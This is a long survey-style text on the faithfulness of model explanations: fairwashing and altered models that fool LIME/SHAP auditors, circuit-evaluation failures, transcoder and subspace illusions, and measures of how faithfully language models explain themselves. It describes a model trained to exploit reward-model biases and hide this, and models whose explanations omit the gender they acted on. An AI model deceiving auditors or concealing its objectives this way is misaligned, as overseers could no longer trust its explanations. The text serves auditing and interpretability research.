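Slack and colleagues altered the model, rather than choosing a misleading explanation of a fixed one, so that an honest user of LIME or SHAP gets a false explanation. Both methods estimate a feature's influence by running the model on artificial variations of a case, many of which resemble no real person. The altered model bases its decisions on race or gender for real people but on an innocuous feature for artificial inputs, so LIME and SHAP rank the innocuous feature as the most important.

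The altered model makes nearly the same predictions for real people as the original, so checking its decisions doesn't reveal the change. The explanation's stated content is badly wrong, because the feature it lists as most important has no effect on real applicants. Like the gradients in Anders and colleagues' theorem, the explanation correctly describes the model's behaviour on inputs that no real person has, and it misleads only as an account of how the model treats people.

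Saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by its influence, have the same weakness. According to Aïvodji and colleagues, Heo and colleagues misled such methods by altering the network. A feature visualisation is an artificial image designed to excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible, and people use it to guess what the unit detects. The unit's response to this image need not resemble its response to photographs, so someone who controls the network could in principle change how the unit responds to the artificial image without changing how it responds to photographs.

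### Detecting manipulated explanations

A fairwashed surrogate usually makes different mistakes in different groups. To narrow the approval gap between men and women, it has to approve some women the model rejected or reject some men the model approved. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector on this observation. For each group, the auditor calculates how often the surrogate approves people the model approved and how often it approves people the model rejected. The detector flags the surrogate if the two groups' rates differ too much, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The auditor needs only the surrogate and the model's decisions about the people who complained.

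They also show why even an honest surrogate tends to flatter an unfair model. Suppose the surrogate approves a share $T$ of the people whom the model approved and a share $F^+$ of those whom it rejected, with the same rates in both groups. Then

$$\Delta_e=(T-F^+)\,\Delta_b$$

With $T=0.95$ and $F^+=0.05$, the surrogate shows only 90 per cent of the model's gap, although nobody intended to deceive. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing an unfair model is impossible to avoid completely. This is too strong in general, because a surrogate whose mistakes differ between groups can reproduce the gap exactly. But such mistakes would bring it closer to triggering their detector.

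In experiments on COMPAS, halving the displayed gap of decision trees that explained a random forest quadrupled the divergence. The researchers then assumed that the company knows about the detector and searches for the fairest surrogate that avoids an alarm. For an AdaBoost model with a statistical parity gap of 0.214, a lenient threshold of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with a gap of zero. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate they found had a gap of 0.107, which still hid half of the model's unfairness.

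An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is unfair may not need the detector. If she knows the decisions and each person's group, she can calculate the model's gap for these people directly. The detector helps determine whether a company manipulated its explanation. An individual applicant usually has neither the other decisions nor the group data, so she must rely on what the company tells her.

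Altered models need a different test. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack using credit and crime data. They built models that decide by gender or race but fool LIME or SHAP, and wrote explanations that named either the true feature or a decoy feature as the most important. In ten cases, they checked whether common quality metrics score the true explanation higher than the false one.

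Two of these metrics change some inputs and measure how much the model's output moves. One changes the supposedly important features, and it ranked a false explanation above the true one in 3 of the 10 cases. The other changes the supposedly unimportant features, and it failed to rank the true explanation first in 7. On the German credit data, the first metric scored the foil 0.148 and the true feature 0.032. The metrics fail because they also use artificial inputs, which are where the altered model behaves differently.

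Their own metric, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the feature the explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar on that feature alone, and predicts the model's decision from its decisions about those people. If the feature drives the decisions, the prediction should usually be right. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten comparisons, with 0.96 to 1.00 for the true feature and 0.68 to 0.77 for the foils.

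This is good evidence that AXE works against one kind of attack, but the tests were easier because each model used a single feature and the foils predicted its decisions much less well. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the decisions, not whether the model uses it. If two features always have equal values, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, AXE must give them the same score. For the bank that rejects by postcode, income would also score highly, because it matches 95 per cent of past decisions. The tests also compared a true explanation with a false one, whereas an auditor often has only one explanation and would have to decide what score is too low.

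### Flexible models and audits

None of these searches compared small and large versions of the same kind of model. The closest evidence comes from a related problem, in which a company shows the auditor one model and switches to another after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the auditor knows which class of models the company uses, for instance decision trees of a certain depth. The company may switch to any model in that class that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions $S$. If $\mathcal{H}(h,S)$ is the set of these models, the room for manipulation is

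$$\max_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}(h,S)}|\mu(h_1)-\mu(h_2)|$$

where $\mu$ is the statistical parity gap. This closely resembles $G$, with the auditor's questions as the acceptance test and whole models in place of explanations.

An auditor can use a model's answers about some people to narrow down how it could treat others, unless the model comes from a class that can fit any set of decisions. Godinot and colleagues prove that, for such a class, no way of choosing questions beats picking people at random. In their experiments with common models for tabular data, classes with larger capacity were harder to audit robustly, and the room for manipulation was strongly connected to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels.

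This supports the idea that the gap grows with the model, but only up to a point. Once a class of models can fit any set of decisions about the people in question, extra capacity adds no candidates, so the room for manipulation stays the same. Godinot and colleagues note that current models for tables and images can already fit very large training sets almost perfectly. Much of the increase may therefore occur among models that are small by current standards.

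## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Anyone with a model's decisions can calculate how much unfairness a false explanation hides, but there is usually no comparable check for circuits. When two accepted circuits for GPT-2 share hardly any connections, at least one of them must be far from the truth, but nobody can tell which. To measure directly how far a circuit is from the true mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know, and the surest way to know it is to build the mechanism into the network themselves.

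### Planting a mechanism

The tool Tracr compiles short programs directly into the parameters of a transformer. The resulting networks are unusual in that most of their parameters are zero and they use only a small part of their capacity, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinarily trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains new networks to carry out such programs in a prescribed way.

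Gupta and colleagues first decide which component of the network will carry out each step of the program. During training, they make the swaps that measure interchange accuracy and penalise any difference between the outputs of the network and the program. Components with no assigned step could still affect the output, and these swaps wouldn't reveal it because they never touch those components. For example, if the program computes $3x+2$ and only one of the network's three components is supposed to take part, the other two could still contribute to the answer. The researchers therefore add a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap activations in a component with no assigned step. They train each network until both kinds of swap give the right result every time on the validation data.

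InterpBench has 86 networks. One implements a simplified circuit for the task with Mary and John, and the other 85 implement compiled programs. Testing methods on networks with known mechanisms can reveal differences that earlier tests missed. ACDC deletes connections if replacing them hardly changes the output, while Subnetwork Probing learns which parts to keep by optimisation. The two methods had been about equally good at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on the 16 main InterpBench networks.

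These networks are very small, and each performs only one task. The second penalty also lets an unassigned component add a constant to the output, as long as swaps don't change that constant. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, which removes such constants, unassigned components affected the output. They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable.

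### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablation, which means replacing part of a network's internal signals to see what depends on them. They keep the circuit running, replace the signals outside it, and compare the output with the intact network's. The replacement can be the signal from another prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zero. Researchers usually call the result a faithfulness score, although it compares only outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a circuit can score higher than another of the same size that reproduces the network's behaviour better.

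They call this misranking. Let $F$ be the score, which measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the network's on one set of prompts. Let $Q$ be the share of answers on a separate set of prompts for which the circuit agrees with the network (on one task, the share of answers that are correct). If $B$ is the better circuit and $W$ the worse one, misranking means

$$Q(B) > Q(W)\quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

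Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which other researchers had already worked out the circuits in ordinary language models. In the first experiment, they removed some parts of the known circuit at random and added the same number from outside it. When they compared the edited circuits in pairs, 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs were misranked on each of the 14 tasks, even though $F$ and $Q$ both used resampling.

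The most extreme case with a planted mechanism is task 93, an InterpBench network. With zeros as the replacement, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one. In those comparisons, the worse circuit's rate of agreement with the network was on average 61.29 percentage points below the better one's. Since the planted circuit agrees with the network on 99.89 per cent of answers, at least one edited circuit must have outscored it while getting more than 60 per cent of answers wrong. That edited circuit would pass at any pass mark the planted circuit meets. If distance is the share of answers that the explanation gets wrong, $G$ is at least 0.6 for this network and this test.

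Much of that figure probably comes from using zeros instead of resampling. Resampling on the same network misranked only 1.1 per cent of these comparisons, with an average loss of 0.07 points. The planted circuit may depend on constants from unassigned components, and zeros would remove those constants while resampling would leave them roughly in place.

Geng and colleagues then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times per task. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP applies Subnetwork Probing to connections. The table covers the four language-model tasks and compares circuits that the same method found.

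| Method | Misranked pairs, resampling | Average loss | Misranked pairs, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% | 4.07 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% | 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% | 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% | 11.75 points |

With resampling, choosing by score gave the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, but the average loss was never more than 2 points. Each circuit answered 100 test prompts three times, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals may be sampling noise. The edited circuits are better evidence, because with resampling on the language-model tasks, 333 of their 2,879 reversals lost at least 5 points.

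Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive signals from outside it. When an experimenter replaces those signals, the components compute on combinations of inputs they might never receive in normal operation. This can disturb one circuit more than another, and the less disturbed circuit may get the higher score even if it is a worse account of the network.

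To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point, all of which stayed misranked on new prompts. They then restored some of the intact network's signals around both circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration gave the better circuit the higher score, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the signal groups, typically the inputs to a single component. But the search made up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result would be more convincing if we knew how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking.

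A more basic limitation is that $Q$ also relies on ablation. It comes from running the circuit while resampling the rest of the network, so the "better" circuit is better only under those conditions. A circuit could also give the same answers as the network every time but use a different mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the score fails when judged against behaviour.

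With a planted circuit, one could instead compare an explanation's content with the truth, but the result depends on how one writes the truth down. For one network, a direct translation of the planted circuit has 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to make it run as intended. If those 587 include all 30, the two descriptions share 5 per cent of their combined connections, which puts them 0.95 apart. That is about the distance between the two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found by deliberate search.

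### Replacement parts that work differently

Some researchers train a more readable part to imitate a component of a language model, and then explain the imitation. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* presents a method for building a replacement model this way. One such part is a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input using only a few active units, called features. If the predictions are accurate, researchers may accept the transcoder's features as an account of the layer.

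Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how this can go wrong. The original layer replaces each input number with its absolute value, using two ReLU units per number:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical. This repeated input $p$ has a 1 in its first three positions and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature,

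$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

which becomes active on $p$ and outputs $p$. The output is correct, but the original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially. The false feature appears because training rewards sparsity: the honest solution needs three active features for $p$, and the memorised one needs a single feature. In Olah's tests, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether the feature appeared.

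Someone who inspected this transcoder would conclude that the layer had memorised $p$, and would mispredict the effects of small changes to $p$. Changing the first number in $p$ affects only the first output in the real layer, but it affects the first three in the transcoder.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare slopes as well as outputs. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Training then also penalises

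$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{layer}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$$

where $v$ is a random vector, which avoids the cost of calculating the whole matrix. This removed the memorised feature. Olah calls the results very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where one unit often helps to represent several features.

The explanation can also diverge only so far, because an ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to reproduce that layer's output. It can't replace a long computation with an entirely different algorithm. The limit is looser for the cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*, whose features can contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports tests on a toy model of Boolean logic with a known mechanism. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps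 as a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties favored this. If A causes B and B causes the answer, the explanation might instead show A and B each contributing directly. The outputs match, but an engineer interrupting the chain at B would misjudge the effect.

Preliminary evidence suggests that similar discrepancies occur in real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes point to sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. This type of error could grow with depth because deeper networks have room for longer chains, but that is a conjecture.

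### Dormant pathways

An intervention can change a model's output just as an explanation predicts even though the explanation is false. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this for a common test in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units. They test this by swapping activations between runs along that direction only.

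In one example, a network has an input $x$ and three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the output equals $x$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

We now run the network on 1 and copy in the activation from a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, as it would if the first two units carried the input. The difference between the runs came from the first unit, and copying it along this direction activated the second.

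Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. An automated search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although Wang and colleagues had earlier found that this layer contributed little. Copying the activation along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output shrank the reduction to 13.5 per cent. Copying the activation of the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference.

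For comparison, they tested a direction in the main stream of signals between layers, which must carry the information about name order. Its effect was 140.7 per cent before the same removal and 127.5 per cent after it. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. A stricter acceptance test, based on how often the predicted name changed, would have separated the two directions from the start. The first direction changed it in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and the second in 74.8 per cent.

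In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The check could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, although they say the examples have moved the field forward.

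The toy network somewhat supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues point out that one can rotate the coordinates of the three hidden units so that the suspicious direction takes the role of the third unit. Nothing in the network makes one set of coordinates the right one, so $e^*$ depends on which description we choose, even if we know every parameter.

Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also find it implausible that the layer really contains two signals about name order that normally cancel out, because the same would then have to be true of nearly every similar layer between two components that exchange information. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the division of a transformer into components has a special status in explanations. If it does, their GPT-2 result is a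 good example of an accepted explanation that names the wrong place. However, the result is still judged against an earlier analysis by other researchers, so a network with the signal planted in a known layer would be a stronger test.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The easiest way to get a model whose true explanation is known is to give a network random parameters. Such a network has no skill to explain, apart from rare accidents such as the untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. An explanation that attributes a learned skill to it is false.

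*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions, because they didn't correct for testing so many locations. The paper collects similar results for neural networks. Maps of important pixels can look plausible even when the network's parameters have been randomised, and other methods have found readable features, circuits and higher-level algorithms in random networks.

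The proposed remedy starts with a control. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and records how well each resulting explanation fits. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the fit for the real network and $T_b$ the fit for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies that all fit worse than the real network, this is 1/21, or 0.048. The control is practical for large models because it requires no retraining, and some versions need at most one pass through the network.

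*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to probes, which are simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes in every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much more accurately than guessing did, but they were not distinguishable in any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

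A third experiment used a probe to predict the coordinates of places from their names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The word representations at the input already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and they still explained 38 per cent after passing through layers with random parameters. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but the network may have done little to produce it. If an explanation only has to beat guessing, "this layer has learned to recognise sentiment" can be accepted even when the network has learned nothing.

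The control can't rule out a false explanation that fits the trained network better than it would fit a random one. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are equally small, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. But if a researcher sets A to 0 while the input is 1, the network still outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only A predicts 0. Setting B to 0 in the same way rules out the circuit with only B, which leaves the complete circuit.

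More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them, and the distances between them would give a lower bound on $G$. The paper also argues that, when the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, a spurious fit becomes more likely as the set of candidates gets larger and more complex. This agrees with Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive counts, in which wider networks had more accepted circuits, but the experiments with probes didn't vary network size.

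### Descriptions of activations in English

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, produce explanations that anyone can read. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an internal activation $h$ into four or five short pieces of English text. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards a small distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The success measure is the share of variance explained,

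$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. For three Claude models it was about 0.6 to 0.8. Reconstruction alone would not keep the text readable, so training starts from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from that style.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this test checks whether a description identifies the activation, but not whether it is right about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half, in which case deleting the second half or replacing it with a similarly worded false claim would hardly change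 the score. Such an explanation could pass however wrong it was about the state's purpose.

They support this with a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, which is some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. But removing false claims related to the context increased it more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. The results were noisy, and they don't extend to claims about what the model was doing with the text it had read, because all the claims tested were about the text itself. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

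Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which confirms that the activation influences the rhyme. Other claims are harder to confirm, such as that the model believes it is being tested. Descriptions that say this become more or less frequent as expected when researchers make prompts more or less realistic, but the same would happen if the activation only reflected that a prompt looked artificial. The test can't distinguish these two explanations, which have very different implications for whether the model would behave differently once deployed.

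A test on a planted behaviour produced the most favourable result. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide this. An auditing agent with access to a natural language autoencoder identified the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not achieved. The autoencoder's descriptions therefore contained useful clues about a hidden objective, which good reconstruction alone would not guarantee. However, an auditor can reach the right conclusion from a mixture of true and false descriptions, so the result does not establish how accurate the individual claims were.

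Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where people need it most, because a deployed model with a hidden objective has no planted answer to check against. That is a fair objection to treating a description as proof, but it applies to most methods for finding hidden objectives. Researchers could at least estimate the error rate by planting different objectives that produce the same visible behaviour and counting how often the descriptions match the planted objective.

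## Explanations compared across model sizes

Researchers have planted known mechanisms mostly in very small networks, so they compare models of different sizes using tests that don't require a known mechanism. They change the input, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether the explanation would have led a reader to expect the result. Most of this work concerns models' explanations of their own answers. Findings conflict on whether larger models explain themselves more or less faithfully, largely because the tests define faithfulness differently.

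### Predicting a model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies a normalised form of simulatability gain to 18 models from five families. The researchers turned rows of six public tabular datasets into short descriptions, each with a question that has two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. A seventh dataset describes crashes in which a self-driving car can kill either of two groups of people. The model answers a question, explains its answer, and then answers a related question. In the tabular datasets, the related question differs from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age. There were 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset.

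Five language models acted as readers. Each predicted the second answer twice, once from the two questions and the first answer alone, and once with the explanation as well. If $A_0$ is the readers' average accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the readers' errors that the explanations remove. For Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, the explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 71.18 to 81.44 per cent. They removed 10.26 of the 28.82 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.356, or about 36 per cent. A negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse.

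| Family | Models, smallest first | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

The gain rises steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters has the highest score. The proprietary families show no clear trend. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so the table orders these models by their place in the product range. The researchers ran these experiments in January 2026, before the current generation of models.

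Training may matter as much as size. The researchers also tested Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from successive stages of its training. The gain stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text, and rose during the later stages that turn it into an assistant. A difference in faithfulness between two models of different sizes can therefore come from how they were trained.

### What a high gain rewards

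The size of the gain depends on the reader. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini from 77.9 to 83.2 per cent, and that of Qwen 3 32B, a weaker reader, from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent. They also reduced all five readers' bias towards expecting a model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, the readers wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and in 12 to 20 per cent with it. An explanation may therefore score well partly because it makes the reader expect less change, regardless of the reasons it gives.

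The order of the models can even reverse depending on what the reader knows beforehand. In a second experiment with the Qwen 3 family, the researchers compared readers who had the first answer and its explanation with readers who had neither. The smallest model now had the largest gain instead of the smallest. It gives the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so a reader learns a lot from seeing one answer, even without the explanation.

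The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma models. It fell in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations by other models still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the original gain, so most of it comes from a sensible account that another model could have written without access to the first model's workings. The models may decide for similar reasons, but the measure still depends only weakly on whether an explanation describes the particular model in question.

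### Explanations that leave every reader wrong

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict the second answer wrongly after reading it. This happened in 15.1 per cent of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and 7.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B. The rate also fell in the Gemma family, from 12.9 per cent for the smallest model to 6.2 per cent for the largest. For the proprietary models it ranged from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent, and it was higher for the larger Gemini model (7.8 per cent) than for the smaller one (5.8 per cent).

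The example of GPT-5.2 and the swapped genders is one of these cases. In the original crash question, continuing into a barrier would kill the four men in the car, and swerving would kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the grounds that this is generally better than swerving into people. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Both choices kill the men, but the explanation doesn't mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two answers with a similar explanation. The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so chance could account for a single pair like this.

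An explanation counts as "highly misleading" whenever all five readers are wrong with it, even if they were already wrong without it, so the term doesn't imply that the explanation changed their minds. In the crash example, a reader who knew only that GPT-5.2 had chosen to continue might well have expected it to continue again. Without the explanation, readers were wrong about GPT-5.2 in 27.5 per cent of cases on average, so its 7.7 per cent rate of highly misleading explanations could in principle consist entirely of errors that the explanations failed to correct. The published rates are therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation turned all five readers from right to wrong.

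Some of these cases may also involve a good explanation followed by an unusual answer. The researchers calculated that a reader who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would achieve a gain of 77.8 per cent, which corresponds to an error rate of about 6 per cent. The comparable rate for Gemma 3 27B is about 3 per cent.

Negative gains are better evidence of misleading explanations, because they are measured on the same readers with and without the explanation. On the crash questions, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4 per cent, so readers made about 30 per cent more errors with its explanations than without them. All four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had significantly negative gains on these questions. The average gain across all 18 models was 6.0 per cent on the crash questions and 42.8 per cent on questions about diabetes.

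The researchers conclude that the failures occur mainly because the models have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most for the task, rather than because they hide a bias. In the questions about breast cancer, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the related question changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the questions about income, changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference to the rate.

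### Inserted words

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted one word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the word. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether a description of a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 per cent. When they added the word "greyish" to describe a nearby building, it switched to "yes" with a probability of 93.8 per cent, but its explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground.

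An explanation that repeats the entire question mentions every inserted word, so a simple count of mentions is easy to game. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Let $h$ be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other inserted words that they mention, and $k$ the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of others. Then the correlation is

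$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(hk+f)\,\big((1-h)k+1-f\big)}}$$

Suppose $h=0.8$ and $f=0.4$. If half of the inserted words change the answer, the correlation is 0.41. If only one in 21 changes it, the correlation is 0.17, although the explanations are just as informative. This could distort comparisons between model sizes. If inserted words change larger models' answers less often, the correlation will make those models' explanations look worse than they are.

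To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues also used a score that depends only on $h$ and $f$, and measured it for both brief and detailed explanations. All their measures improved with model size within each family, and this score had the strongest relationship with size. The number and range of models make this the broadest evidence for a positive trend. But the test only checks whether a word appears in the explanation, so an explanation that mentions "greyish" and says it made no difference would pass.

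### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also explain its answer by showing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations from ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model classifies a text and is then asked to edit it as little as possible so that its own classification would change. The same model then classifies the edited text, and the explanation counts as faithful if the label changes. The paper reports the share of texts for which this happens.

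This share had a correlation of 0.87 with model size. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, each doubling of size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in faithfulness. The trend can't continue for long because the scale ends at 100. The models ranged from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, and those roughly six doublings already amount to more than 70 points.

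Making a successful edit also takes little self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review will change the output of any competent classifier. Larger models are better at the task and at following instructions, and both would raise the score.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make explanations more plausible but less faithful. When they told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the passages people had marked as important, but changed the models' answers less often.

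### Concepts instead of words

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of whole concepts, such as a person's age or gender. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a male and a female applicant for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

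A second language model changes one concept in a question at a time. The question's score is the correlation, across all its concepts, between how much each change shifts the tested model's answers and how often that model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.

According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, faithfulness fell with size in these experiments. The evidence for a size trend is weak because the experiments cover only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose sizes are not public. The correlation can also fall when a newer model mentions more concepts that hardly matter, even if it still mentions all the important ones.

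The choice of questions may also explain part of the disagreement. Matton and colleagues used one task about social bias and one about medicine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported gains of 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B on questions about social stereotypes, compared with about 35 per cent for each model on the main datasets. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) had already found that faithfulness depends on the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

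### Opposite trends in the same models

The clearest evidence that the choice of measure can decide the trend comes from Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They applied three measures to the same Gemma 2 models on the same questions:

- The first inserts words, as Siegel and colleagues do. A model passes if its answer stays the same or its explanation mentions the word.
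- CC-SHAP comes from Parcalabescu and Frank's *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It uses SHAP to estimate how much each word of the question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation, then compares the two patterns.
- Causal faithfulness, which Yeo and colleagues propose, makes a similar comparison inside the network. They change some words so that the model's answer changes, then copy back the original internal signals at one word and one layer at a time. The effect of each copy indicates how much that signal matters, and they compare the pattern for the answer with the pattern for the explanation.

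The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, for the chat versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

| Task | Inserted words | CC-SHAP | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57, 57, 59 | 74, 89, 15 | 25, 39, 37 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 56, 64, 63 | 64, 91, 54 | 11, 41, 39 |
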